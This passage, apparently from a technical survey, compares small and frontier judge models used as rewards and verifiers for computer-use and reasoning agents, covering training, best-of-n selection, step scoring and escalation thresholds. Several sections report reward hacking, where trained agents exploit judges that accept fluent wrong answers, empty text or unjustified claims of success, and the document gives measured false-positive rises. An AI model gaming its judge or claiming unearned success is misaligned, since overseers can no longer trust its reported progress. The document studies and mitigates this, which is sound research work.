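| OS-Themis | 22.5% | 17.6% | 25.6% | 42.8% |

SeekJudge beat the checking programs by 3.3 points on the test tasks, averaged over both agents, with a standard error of 1.15 points based on three pairs of repeated runs. Most of the gain comes from UI-TARS. For Qwen3-VL the lead is 1.5 points, which is within one standard error, and in the operating-system domain the checking programs did better. The standard error doesn't include the uncertainty from having so few test tasks.

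On the training tasks, agents trained on the checking programs' verdicts scored more than seven points higher. This is unsurprising, because they had trained on the same checks that later scored them. Training ran for 75 updates of eight tasks each, so each agent saw every training task roughly 25 to 50 times. The agents trained on the programs' verdicts may have learned habits that satisfied those checks but did not carry over to new tasks.

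SeekJudge also gives a more detailed reward. A checking program returns 0 or 1, so if all eight attempts at a task fail, GRPO gets no training signal from them. SeekJudge scores each attempt on a continuous scale and adds a term for the quality of the individual steps, so it can still give the better failed attempts a higher reward.

The ablation does not show whether this caused the improvement. For UI-TARS in Impress, test success was 30.4% with the checking programs, 35.9% with a yes-or-no verdict from SeekJudge, 33.6% with its continuous score and 38.8% with the step scores added. The difference between two single runs has a standard error of nearly three points, so only the gap between 30.4% and 38.8% is clear.

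Wan and colleagues used labels from the checking programs, which SeekJudge was being compared with, to fit the formula that turns SeekJudge's ratings into a reward. The labels covered about 1,000 attempts by the untrained agents. CUAJudge and OS-Themis received no such adjustment. When the researchers used a formula fitted on other data instead, test success for UI-TARS in Impress was 36.5%, still six points above the result with the checking programs.

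No reported run used a judge identified as a frontier model. Wan and colleagues do not say which models CUAJudge and OS-Themis used during training. In their tests on stored trajectories, CUAJudge used GPT-5-mini or Qwen3-VL-8B, and OS-Themis used Qwen3-VL-8B. The main text of the OS-Shepherd paper reports no agent trained with OS-Shepherd, so it provides no comparison either. The published evidence therefore shows that small judges can match GPT-4.1 and one set of checking programs, but not that they can match a judge such as Opus 4.8.

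### How far the judge and the programs drifted apart

The checking programs scored every training attempt in the SeekJudge experiment, even when a model supplied the reward, so each agent's apparent progress can be checked against the programs' scores. The table gives the changes for Qwen3-VL-8B over training, in percentage points.

| Judge | Rise in attempts the judge accepted | Rise in attempts the programs accepted | Unconfirmed rise |
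|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge-9B | 13.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | 25.0 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 |

At the start of training, CUAJudge accepted 7.4 points fewer attempts than the checking programs, but by the end it accepted 17.7 points more. A test on stored trajectories before training would have shown that it was cautious and given little warning of this change. The programs may have wrongly rejected some real successes that CUAJudge accepted, but that is unlikely to explain a rise of 25 points, since SeekJudge's agents worked on the same tasks.

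OS-Themis had the smallest unconfirmed rise but also gave one of the poorest rewards. It was much stricter than the programs throughout, and the agents trained with it improved little. A judge that is hard to exploit must still reward enough successes for the agent to learn.

### Stronger judges and reward hacking

The clearest evidence on judge strength comes from mathematics. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained language models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school maths problems. The judges received a proposed solution, but not the correct answer, and output yes or no without reasoning. At the start, each judge's threshold accepted 80% of the correct solutions.

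The table shows the results for the smaller model, which initially solved 33% of the test problems. The ranking score is the measure used earlier for decision models.

| Judge | Ranking score at the start | False positive rate at the start | False positive rate, steps 101–150 | True accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 27% | 86% | 25% |
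| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 27% | 89% | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.759 | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 45% | 99% | 9% |

Judges that ranked solutions better at the start were generally harder to exploit, as was the larger judge within each family. But size was a poor predictor across families. The three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended with false positive rates of 47%, 76% and 89%. Even the best judge became three times as likely to accept a wrong solution. The wrong solutions it came to accept were mostly fluent and looked ordinary, but had a mistake in the set-up or the arithmetic.

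None of the judges produced a detectable gain in true accuracy. For the 0.5-billion-parameter model, the judges may not be the reason, because rewards based on the correct answers produced no clear gain either. Those rewards raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 points, so it learned less from the judges' rewards than it could have.

Wang found no support for the idea that reward hacking begins when the agent catches up with its judge. In two planned comparisons, the judge with the larger lead over the model it was scoring began accepting wrong solutions sooner, in one case 3.5 times sooner. With only 12 combinations of model and judge, the study could not separate the effect of the judge's skill from the effect of its lead. It also included no judge above 8 billion parameters, so extending the trend to frontier models is a guess.

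A verifier can be highly accurate and still have a flaw that models exploit during training. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied judges that compare a maths answer with the correct one but sometimes accept empty or meaningless text. One small fine-tuned verifier was 97.9% accurate on ordinary answers, but the models trained against it exploited a flaw in all three runs on hard problems. Its base model was only 93.3% accurate but was better at rejecting certain abnormal answers, and it was exploited in one of three runs.

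The researchers could predict which flaw a model would exploit first by multiplying how often the untrained model produced a certain kind of bad answer by how often the judge accepted it. This product, which they call exposure, identified the first flaw in all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, while the judge's false positive rate alone identified it in six. The bad answers were so rare in the original model that the researchers had to fine-tune it to produce them. In control runs without this step, the model never discovered the flaws.

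Agents that use computers need no such help, because they already claim success after many failed attempts. Suppose 30% of attempts end with an unjustified claim and the judge accepts 40% of those claims. An update with 256 attempts would then reward about 31 failures, even at the first step. In the main maths runs, the models exploited only flaws that initially produced at least about two rewarded answers per update. In three further runs, however, the models later switched from one flaw to a second that had started below that level. Two is therefore not a strict threshold, and it may not apply to agents, but 31 is far above it.

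The risk is greater on difficult tasks. Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard problems, which the way GRPO sets rewards within a group helps explain. GRPO reinforces an accepted attempt more strongly when fewer attempts in its group are accepted. The attempt's advantage, which sets the strength of reinforcement, is about 2.5 if the judge accepts only that one out of eight, but about 0.35 if it accepts seven. When the agent rarely succeeds at a task, a wrongly accepted failure is often the only rewarded attempt in its group, so it has a strong effect on training.

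A frontier judge may not catch the failures that a small one misses. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon et al., 2026) trained chat models to refuse harmful requests, using the decision model Jev as the judge. Human reviewers found 10 harmful responses that Jev had rated safe with high confidence. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught only one of them. The sample is tiny, and the two reviewers often disagreed, so these may have been unclear cases.

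### Using the probability as the reward

With Jev, the form of the reward mattered as well as the choice of judge. When Lee and colleagues used Jev's probability that a response was safe as the reward, the amount of harm that Jev passed with high confidence fell in all 11 runs, according to their main reference judge. When they rounded that probability to 0 or 1 in two further runs, the harm passed with high confidence rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points.

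Rounding removes useful distinctions between responses. In the rounded runs, all eight responses received the same reward for 92% of the harmful prompts, so GRPO learned nothing from those prompts. With probabilities as rewards, this happened for 70% to 75% of them. In the remaining groups, the rounded rewards also differed by much more, so every mistake had a larger effect.

Probabilities do not give complete protection. When the researchers replaced Jev with an open safety classifier, a second reference judge detected a significant rise in passed harm in one of two runs. SeekJudge's continuous score also did no better than its yes-or-no verdict until the researchers added step scores. However, a developer whose judge already returns probabilities needs nothing extra to keep them.

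### Requiring several judges to agree

A trainer can also reward an attempt only when several verdicts agree. No published training experiment has measured how much this reduces hacking, but tests on stored trajectories give some indication. For the *CODA* judge described earlier, the published figures imply that requiring four sampled verdicts to agree cut the false positive rate on scientific tasks by almost half and lowered success recall by about five points. When the verdicts came from a mixture of tuned and untuned models, the false positive rate fell by about two-thirds.

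Using several verdicts is affordable with small judges. Four verdicts from OS-Shepherd-9B cost about half a cent, compared with 4.5 cents for one from GPT-5.5. Using several verdicts should help less in training than on stored runs, because the agent can gradually learn to fail in ways that all the judges accept.

Combining different model families may delay this. Wang showed a Llama judge wrong solutions that had passed the Qwen judges. It rarely accepted those developed against the weakest Qwen judge, but it accepted some of those developed against the two stronger ones. A second judge from another family would therefore have caught many of them. The shared misses in the safety experiment suggest that this won't always hold, so a trainer should test the second judge on the agent's own failures that the first judge accepted.

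### Retraining the judge during training

As the agent changes, its failures start to differ from those its judge was trained on. A developer can collect recent attempts, have people or a stronger judge label them, and retrain the small judge. The nearest tested example is the 8-billion-parameter judge of Yang and colleagues, because its 12,500 training examples came from online training. They trained it once and kept it fixed, so their result does not show how often a judge needs updating or how much each update would help.

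At GPT-4.1's average price in that study, 12,500 labels from it would cost about $158, less than a third of the cost of using it as the judge for one full run. Collecting three such sets of labels would still cost slightly less than using GPT-4.1 throughout the run, excluding the cost of training the small judge.

Correcting one flaw is unlikely to be enough. In four runs, Lyu and colleagues used a fixed rule to block one known flaw before training began, and each time the model went on to exploit a different one. Their exposure score predicted the new flaw in three of the four runs, so a developer could use it to decide which flaws to correct next. For a computer-use agent, the developer would sort its recent failures into types, then multiply how common each type is by how often the judge accepts it.

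Another option is to give the judge a fixed point of comparison. *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to write browser games and found that its pages worked better but looked worse, because the judge overlooked the visual decline. Penalizing pages that looked clearly worse than a reference page made before training reduced the problem. This approach suits tasks where a good example exists, but it would help less with a task such as changing a setting, where a failed run can look the same as a successful one.

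### Checking against true outcomes

A rising reward is weak evidence of progress, whichever judge is used. A developer needs to check some attempts by other means during training and compare the resulting success rate with the judge's. Such a check may fail to confirm a gain, as happened with the 25-point rise under CUAJudge.

In one of Wang's experiments, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's true accuracy rose 3.7 points by step 40, then fell to 18 points below its starting level by the end of training. Meanwhile, the judge was accepting almost everything. Stopping at step 40 would have avoided the loss, though the early gain looks somewhat larger than it was because the best checkpoint was chosen on the same test problems.

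The overall success rate can hide newly learned mistakes. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore look separately at answers whose reward rose after training. If hacking is more common among these than among all answers, training has probably created new failures rather than just leaving old ones uncorrected. They found this pattern with several reward designs in models that answer questions about images.

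For computer-use agents, the cheapest reliable check is to include some tasks that have a well-tested checking program and not use that program's results in the reward. The agent may behave differently on tasks without such a program, so people should also examine some accepted attempts. If 80% of the accepted attempts are real successes, a random sample of 100 will measure that share to within about eight points. At the pace of the *OSReward* annotators, labelling the sample would take about 80 hours.

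GPT-5.5 could judge the same 100 attempts for about $4.50, but its verdicts cannot replace human labels. When Lee and colleagues had people review responses that Jev had passed and a reference judge had flagged, the reviewers considered only 13.3% of them harmful. The reference judges had overstated the number of confident misses seven- to ninefold. An attempt is worth reviewing when judges disagree, but the disagreement does not show which judge is right.

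## Choosing among several attempts at test time

A verifier's mistakes do less harm in best-of-n selection than in training, because the agent does not learn from them, but they still limit how much the extra attempts can achieve. Small models not trained for verification choose worse than frontier models in most tests, though small models trained for it have done very well. Generating the attempts also tends to cost far more than judging them, so a frontier verifier is easier to afford for selection than for training.

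### Why more attempts stop helping

In the simplest version, the verifier accepts or rejects each attempt. The system then submits a random accepted attempt, or any attempt if the verifier rejected them all. Suppose an agent succeeds 30% of the time and makes eight attempts. Verifier A from the first section accepts 99% of successes and 40% of failures, so it accepts 57.7% of all attempts (0.3 × 0.99 + 0.7 × 0.40). Only 51.5% of the accepted attempts are successes (0.297 ÷ 0.577). The verifier almost never rejects all eight, so the final success rate is about 51%.

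Verifier B accepts 90% of successes and 10% of failures. It accepts only 34% of attempts, but 79.4% of those are successes. It rejects all eight attempts about 3.6% of the time, and the one submitted is then nearly always a failure. The final success rate is about 77%.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the general formula. If c is the share of attempts that are both successful and accepted, and q is the share accepted, then

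success after n attempts = (c ÷ q) × (1 − (1 − q)ⁿ).

The first factor is the verifier's precision, which does not change with more attempts. The second is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one attempt, which approaches 1 as n grows. The formula counts a task with no accepted attempt as a failure. The table uses the original rule instead, but this makes almost no difference to A or B at eight attempts.

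| Attempts | Verifier A | Verifier B | Perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 42% | 47% | 51% |
| 4 | 50% | 65% | 76% |
| 8 | 51% | 77% | 94% |
| 16 | 51% | 79% | 99.7% |
| No limit | 51% | 79% | 100% |

With A, nearly all of the gain comes from the first four attempts. B reaches 58% with three attempts, more than A can reach with any number.

Real judges span this range. With the error rates that Sun and colleagues measured on *OSReward*, the ceiling for the same agent would be 51% with the untuned Qwen3.5-9B, 67% with GPT-5-mini, 73% with OS-Shepherd-9B, 76% with GPT-5.5 and 78% with Claude Opus 4.8. For choosing among attempts, OS-Shepherd-9B is much closer to the frontier models than to Qwen3.5-9B, the model it was trained from.

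*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) described this ceiling for programs checked by incomplete tests. It found that when a wrong submission is penalized, the best number of attempts is often below ten. On a hard task, further attempts mostly give a wrong program more chances to pass. *Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) compared real tests with artificial verifiers that rejected 0% to 75% of wrong programs. Generating more programs helped mainly when the verifier was strong enough to reject the wrong ones.

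More attempts can even lower the success rate. *SkillTV-Bench* (2026) also picks at random among accepted attempts, using stored runs of 14 tasks. A single attempt at these tasks succeeded 22.9% of the time. With ten attempts, the best judge raised success to 45.5%, and a Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge with a rubric raised it to 38.4%. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, success fell slightly below 22.9%. This can happen if a judge accepts failures more readily than successes on some tasks, because each extra attempt then makes a wrong choice more likely.

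The worked example also assumes that every task is equally hard for the agent, which is rarely true. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B solves problems from a maths benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would produce at least one correct answer for 96% of them. The real figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

The choice of verifier matters less when tasks vary in difficulty. Suppose the agent succeeds 60% of the time on half of the tasks and never on the rest, so its average is still 30%. With eight attempts per task, the success rate would be 39% with A, 47% with B and 50% with a perfect verifier. No verifier can help on the tasks the agent never solves, and on the others most of the accepted attempts are correct, even with A.

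### Ranking attempts at the same task

If the judge gives scores, the system can submit the highest-scoring attempt. Then only the ranking of attempts within each task matters. A judge could score every attempt at one task above 90 and every attempt at another below 20 without doing any harm, as long as a successful attempt ranks first for each task.

Pooling results across tasks can make a judge look better at selection than it is. A judge that gives high scores to all attempts at easy tasks will rank many successes above failures from harder tasks, but that doesn't help it choose between two attempts at the same task. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, Iyengar found that the verifier scored a random success above a random failure 79% of the time when the two could come from different tasks, and 75% of the time when they came from the same task.

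A larger group of attempts is harder to choose from. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), which tests judges of research agents, found that the judges were less accurate at picking the verified run from a group with four to seven flawed alternatives than at comparing it with one alternative at a time.

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared small and large verifiers on the same attempts. Qwen3.5-9B made 32 attempts at each task in two benchmarks of command-line work. Three models then scored the attempts: Qwen3.5-9B itself; Tmax-9B, a version of it trained to do such tasks; and GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open-weight models. The table shows how often the attempt each model scored highest succeeded.

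| Verifier | TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 42.0% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.2% | 35.8% |
| Tmax-9B | 55.4% | 37.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 64.6% | 44.0% |
| Perfect choice | 85.0% | 56.2% |

GLM-5.2 achieved 53% and 65% of the possible gain over random choice, compared with 28% to 45% for the small models. The small models did worse partly because they were too lenient. On one task, only one of the 32 attempts had succeeded, but Qwen3.5-9B scored 31 of the 32 as successes. It picked the successful attempt 3% of the time, the same as random choice, while GLM-5.2 always picked it.

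Neither small model was trained as a judge, and such training can reverse the result. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, trained a 4-billion-parameter verifier called Scout on agent trajectories in which people had marked the first mistake. Using Scout to choose among attempts raised agents' success rate from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench and from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench. On BixBench, a set of bioinformatics tasks unlike any in Scout's training data, the rate rose from 50.1% to 53.2%. Scout beat every frontier verifier in the comparison. The agents all worked through text, so the result may not apply to judging screenshots.

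### When a stronger verifier adds little

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a stronger verifier helps most on tasks of medium difficulty. The study used 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o, both to write and to judge answers to questions in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. The judges reasoned in writing and then gave a yes-or-no verdict without seeing the correct answer. The study covers only text reasoning, not agents that work through a screen.

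Judges recognised correct answers less often on harder problems, which lowered success recall, but failure recall showed no consistent trend. Many judges seem to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so they reject a correct answer when their own is wrong. On the hard set, 39.1% of wrong rejections contained a mistake in the judge's own solution.

The strength of the model that wrote the answer mainly affected failure recall. On maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models tend to contradict themselves or make other obvious errors, while strong ones tend to make a mistake early and then reason consistently from it. If a judge accepts 90% of successes and the agent succeeds 30% of the time, lowering failure recall from 68% to 17% reduces the ceiling from 55% to 32%, which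 is hardly better than submitting the first attempt. A verifier that works well with today's agent may therefore be much less useful with a better one.

Zhou and colleagues then compared GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-7B as the verifier. The two raised accuracy by similar amounts, at most about ten percentage points, on the easiest problems, on the hardest problems, and when a strong model had written the answers. On easy problems, both verifiers recognised most correct answers and there was little left to improve. On hard problems, more capable verifiers were not much more accurate. When a strong model had written the answers, both verifiers missed most of the errors. A developer who finds that a small verifier matches a large one should therefore check whether either beats choosing an answer at random.

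A good verifier can sometimes replace a larger agent. On a group of fairly easy maths problems, Gemma2-9B was 10.3 points behind Gemma2-27B. When GPT-4o filtered the answers of both, the gap shrank to 2.5 points, because the smaller model's errors were easier to catch.

### Comparing summaries of whole attempts

Choosing among a desktop agent's attempts requires reading several long series of screenshots. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues, 2026) handles this with a method called Behavior Judge. A model looks at the screenshots before and after each action and writes down what changed. For clicks and drags, it also receives a close-up of the area around the pointer, which helps it notice, for example, that a click on Save had no effect. A second model then reads the summaries of all the attempts, along with each attempt's first and last screenshots, and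 picks the best attempt in a single call.

On OSWorld's desktop tasks, a GPT-5 mini agent succeeded in 49.8% of single attempts. Choosing among ten attempts with Behavior Judge, which compares them directly, raised this to 60.2%. An adapted version of WebJudge, which scored each attempt separately from 1 to 5, reached 50.4%. Its success rate levelled off after about four attempts and dropped at around ten. Separate scores on a coarse scale produce many ties, whereas a direct comparison can focus on the one step where two attempts differ.

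The summaries also helped. Success was 56.0% when the judge received only screenshots, limited to five from each of the ten attempts, and 55.0% when it received a short summary of each whole attempt.

The most useful result for a developer on a budget comes from a test in which an agent built on the open-weight Qwen3-VL-30B made ten attempts at each task. Either the same model or GPT-5 then summarized the attempts and compared the summaries.

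| Model writing the summaries | Model comparing them | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (single attempt) | None | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | Qwen3-VL-30B | 40.9% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3-VL-30B | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | GPT-5 | 49.4% |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 51.5% |

The small model on its own achieved 42% of the gain that GPT-5 did. Using GPT-5 only to compare summaries that the small model had written achieved 88%. Comparing the attempts also costs less than summarizing them. With GPT-5 throughout, an attempt cost 72 cents on average, writing summaries cost 11 cents and comparing ten attempts cost 3 cents.

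Ten attempts at that price cost $7.20. Judging them adds $1.13 if the 11 cents covers one attempt, or 14 cents if it covers all ten. Either way, a cheaper judge would reduce the total only slightly. The judge's price matters more with a small agent such as Fara-7B, whose attempts can each cost less than a verdict from a frontier model.

The user also waits longer. Attempts can run in parallel, but summarising took an average of 433 seconds and comparing took 226, about 11 minutes in total. Half of the comparisons took less than 54 seconds, so a few slow responses raised the average considerably. A system could write the summaries while the agent is still working, as with SeekJudge's notes.

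A GPT-5 agent attempted each of 361 tasks ten times. Selection could affect the result on only 159 of them, because on the rest the attempts all succeeded or all failed. Behavior Judge chose a successful attempt on 78.4% of those 159 tasks, according to OSWorld's checking programs. The figure rose to 92.8% after people reviewed choices that the programs had marked wrong. The reviewers seem to have checked only those choices, so they could not have found any that the programs had wrongly marked correct.

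Most of the remaining mistakes came from faulty summaries. In one, the model missed a minus sign and recorded a photo setting of −17 as 17. In another case, the judge preferred an attempt with many plausible on-screen steps to one in which the agent did the whole job with a short program. A detailed record can evidently make a failed attempt look more convincing.

Mixing agents raises the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, but the judge still has to choose a successful one. With four attempts split between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, at least one succeeded on 79.1% of tasks, and the attempt Behavior Judge chose succeeded on 71.6%. With one attempt each from GPT-5, Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 and GPT-5 mini, the first figure rose to 80.5% but the second fell to 68.4%.

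### Choosing each action before it happens

Repeated attempts work only if each can start from the same state and leave nothing behind. A virtual machine makes this possible for files and settings, but not for a shared mailbox or an online shop. *WEB-SHEPHERD* (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that tries eight times to book a non-refundable plane ticket. Choosing the best of the eight attempts does not undo the other bookings. The paper's verifier therefore compares possible actions before the agent takes one.

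Web-Shepherd first turns the user's instruction into a checklist of about three to five sub-goals. For each proposed action, it writes brief feedback and then judges whether each sub-goal is complete, in progress or not complete. The software reads the probabilities of these answers and calculates

step score = average over the checklist of P(yes) + 0.5 × P(in progress).

Suppose the judge gives three sub-goals probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0 for "yes" and 0.1, 0.6 and 0.1 for "in progress". With half credit for "in progress", the sub-goals score 0.95, 0.5 and 0.05, and the action scores their average, 0.5. The half credit means an action can score higher for moving the task forward even if it completes no sub-goal.

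To train it, Kim and colleagues had people write instructions and carry them out on real websites. GPT-4o wrote the checklists. Several models proposed alternative actions, which served as the wrong answers after a filter removed some valid ones. The researchers used the resulting set of about 40,000 comparisons of actions to fine-tune models with 3 and 8 billion parameters.

In the main test, each judge ranked an expert's action against four others. The table shows the share of tasks on which the judge put the expert's action first at every step. All the judges read text and received a checklist.

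| Judge | Mind2Web, new domains | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 1.7% | 5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.4% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 11.6% | 15% |
| Web-Shepherd 3B | 47.1% | 60% |
| Web-Shepherd 8B | 61.2% | 85% |

This measure is strict, because one wrong step fails the whole task. The WebArena results are all multiples of 5%, so that set probably contains only about 20 tasks. Web-Shepherd was also trained on comparisons built in much the same way as the test, and a prompted judge may sometimes have chosen a different action that would also have worked. Still, Web-Shepherd's lead is too large and consistent to be due to chance.

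Adding screenshots did not reliably help. Web-Shepherd 3B rose from 60% to 65% on WebArena but fell from 47.1% to 37.2% on the new domains.

The researchers then used the judges to guide agents through 165 live WebArena tasks. At each step, the agent proposed five actions and carried out the one with the highest score.

| Judge choosing the action | GPT-4o mini as agent | GPT-4o as agent |
|---|---|---|
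| None | 23.6% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o mini, with checklist | 24.2% | 26.7% |
| Web-Shepherd 3B | 32.1% | 37.0% |
| Web-Shepherd 8B | 34.6% | 39.4% |

With the 8-billion-parameter judge, the cheap agent solved about 18 more tasks and slightly outperformed an unguided GPT-4o. The agents did worse with a poor step judge than with none. GPT-4o mini lowered the stronger agent's success rate and, when it judged without a checklist, cut the cheap agent's to 15.8%. The live test did not include GPT-4o as a judge, so it does not show whether a frontier model would have guided the agents as well as the 8-billion-parameter judge did.

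Kim and colleagues estimate that Web-Shepherd 3B, run on an A100 GPU rented at $1.19 an hour, costs about a tenth as much as GPT-4o mini and a hundredth as much as GPT-4o. The saving matters because judging every candidate takes many calls. The same researchers estimate that a GPT-4o tree search, which explores many possible paths, costs about $14,000 for WebArena's 812 tasks, or $17 per task.

Choosing step by step also has a drawback, because the agent stays on one plan. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues point out that it may commit to a difficult route and never try an easier one. It also has to generate and score alternatives at every step, even when the right action is obvious. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) reduces this work for coding agents with a 4-billion-parameter verifier that scores the agent's first proposal and has the agent generate alternatives only when the score suggests they are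 worthwhile.

### Combining several weak verifiers

A developer can combine many poor verifiers instead of training one good one. A plain vote counts every verdict equally, even though some are stronger evidence than others. By Bayes' rule, an acceptance multiplies the odds that an attempt succeeded by the verifier's success recall divided by its false positive rate. This factor is about 2.5 for verifier A (0.99 ÷ 0.40) and 9 for B (0.90 ÷ 0.10). A rejection divides the odds by 60 for A and by 9 for B, because A rarely rejects a successful attempt.

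If an agent succeeds 30% of the time and the two verifiers' errors are independent, an attempt that both accept has a 91% chance of having succeeded. The chance is 11% if only verifier A accepts it and 6% if only verifier B does. A plain vote would treat these last two cases the same.

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan et al., 2026) presents Weaver, a method that applies this rule with few labelled answers. Weaver converts each verifier's scores into yes-or-no votes, discards the least useful verifiers and estimates the accuracy of the others from how often they agree. If errors are independent, the agreement between two verifiers depends only on their error rates and the share of answers that are correct. The researchers estimate that share from labels for 1% of the questions, then find the error rates that best fit the agreement among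 all pairs of verifiers.

Weaver chooses among answers by combining the judgments of 33 open models with up to 72 billion parameters. In a test on four sets of maths, science and general-knowledge questions, Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question. On average, the first answer was right 68.4% of the time and the most common answer 72.2%. Choosing by the average score of ten leading reward models gave 69.1%, while Weaver reached 87.7%. At least one of the 100 answers was right for 91.9% of questions, so Weaver chose a correct answer for most of the questions that had one.

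Running 33 verifiers on 100 answers takes a lot of computation, so the researchers trained one 400-million-parameter model to predict Weaver's combined score. It kept more than 98% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computation for judging by 99.97%. Total computation fell by about 97%, since Llama still had to write the answers. However, they trained the small model for a specific task, using 80% of a dataset and testing it on the rest, so the result does not show that it could judge a different kind of question.

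This method is less promising for computer-use judges because they tend to misjudge the same trajectories. If two judges have B's error rates and always make the same mistakes, the second acceptance adds no information. The chance of success stays at 79%, but Weaver's formula would give 97%. Shared mistakes also distort the estimated error rates, because the method treats agreement as a sign of accuracy. Saad-Falcon and colleagues saw smaller gains as they added verifiers, partly for this reason. Weighting could still help a developer whose judges differ widely in strictness, but the Weaver experiments included no agent trajectories.

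Shared errors can make extra verdicts harmful. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to one set of maths problems passed at least six of eight judges. A majority vote lowers precision when it raises the false positive rate by a larger factor than it raises success recall. Suppose an agent succeeds 30% of the time and each verdict accepts a correct attempt 90% of the time. If 40% of the failures are deceptive and pass 80% of the time, while the rest pass 2% of the time, one verdict gives 54% precision. A majority of very many verdicts would accept every success but also every deceptive failure, which lowers precision to 52%. Iyengar found that majority votes by real judges lowered precision on those maths problems but not on a set of graduate-level science questions, so a developer has to test for this effect on labelled attempts.

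## Sending only the doubtful cases to a frontier model

A small verifier can judge the clear trajectories and send the doubtful ones to a frontier model, which is known as escalation. In tests on text, such systems have matched a frontier judge while sending it between a quarter and three-quarters of the cases. The saving depends on whether the small verifier has low confidence in the cases it gets wrong. Failed runs that look finished are a particular problem because the small verifier may accept them with high confidence and never send them to the frontier model.

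### Accepting, rejecting and escalating

Suppose the small verifier's score is its estimate of the probability that the agent succeeded. The system might accept runs that score above 0.9, reject those below 0.2 and escalate everything in between. If q is the price of a small verdict, p the price of a frontier verdict and e the share of cases escalated, then

cost per verdict = q + e·p.

If a verdict costs $0.0013 from the small model and $0.044 from the frontier model, and the system escalates 20% of cases, the average cost per case is about $0.010. That is about a quarter of the cost of using the frontier model for every case. The small model's price has little effect on this average. If the system escalated half of the cases, the average would rise to $0.023, more than half the cost of using only the frontier model.

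The effect on accuracy depends on which cases the system escalates. Suppose the small verifier gives 1,000 verdicts, 140 of them wrong, and the system escalates 200. The table compares a verifier that is uncertain mostly when it is wrong with one whose uncertainty is unrelated to its mistakes.

| | Uncertainty falls on mistakes | Uncertainty is unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Small verifier's errors among the 200 escalated cases | 100 | 28 |
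| Frontier model's errors on those 200 cases | 60 | 21 |
| Small verifier's errors among the other 800 cases | 40 | 112 |
| Errors that remain | 100 | 133 |

When the small model's uncertainty helps predict its mistakes, the frontier model receives harder cases and so makes more errors. The system still ends with 100 errors, slightly fewer than the 105 the frontier model would make if it judged every case and erred at the rate of 21 in 200. When the uncertainty is unrelated to the mistakes, the developer pays for the same 200 frontier verdicts but removes only seven errors.

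*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) gives the general formula. If a is the small verifier's overall accuracy, and S and F are the small and frontier models' accuracy on the escalated cases, then

accuracy = a + e × (F − S).

If the small verifier's uncertainty is useful, the combined accuracy is 86% + 20% × (70% − 50%) = 90%. Escalating cases on which both models are equally accurate doesn't improve overall accuracy, even if the small verifier gets most of them wrong.

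### Where to set the thresholds

Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, prove that two thresholds are the best possible rule when the small verifier is well calibrated. Let A be the cost of a wrong acceptance and B the cost of a wrong rejection, both measured in frontier verdicts. For a run with score w, accepting has an expected cost of A(1 − w), rejecting costs Bw and escalating costs 1. The cheapest choice is therefore to

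- reject when w < 1/B,
- accept when w > 1 − 1/A,
- escalate in between.

If a wrong acceptance costs as much as 20 frontier verdicts and a wrong rejection as much as five, the system should accept runs that score above 0.95, reject those below 0.20, and escalate the rest. If replacing a wrongly rejected success costs less than one frontier verdict, rejecting a run is cheaper than escalating it, whatever its score. In that case, a developer who filters a cheap agent's runs for fine-tuning might do better to discard the doubtful ones.

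The proof assumes that the strong verifier is always right. Frontier judges make mistakes, so a developer who uses one should escalate somewhat fewer cases than these thresholds suggest.

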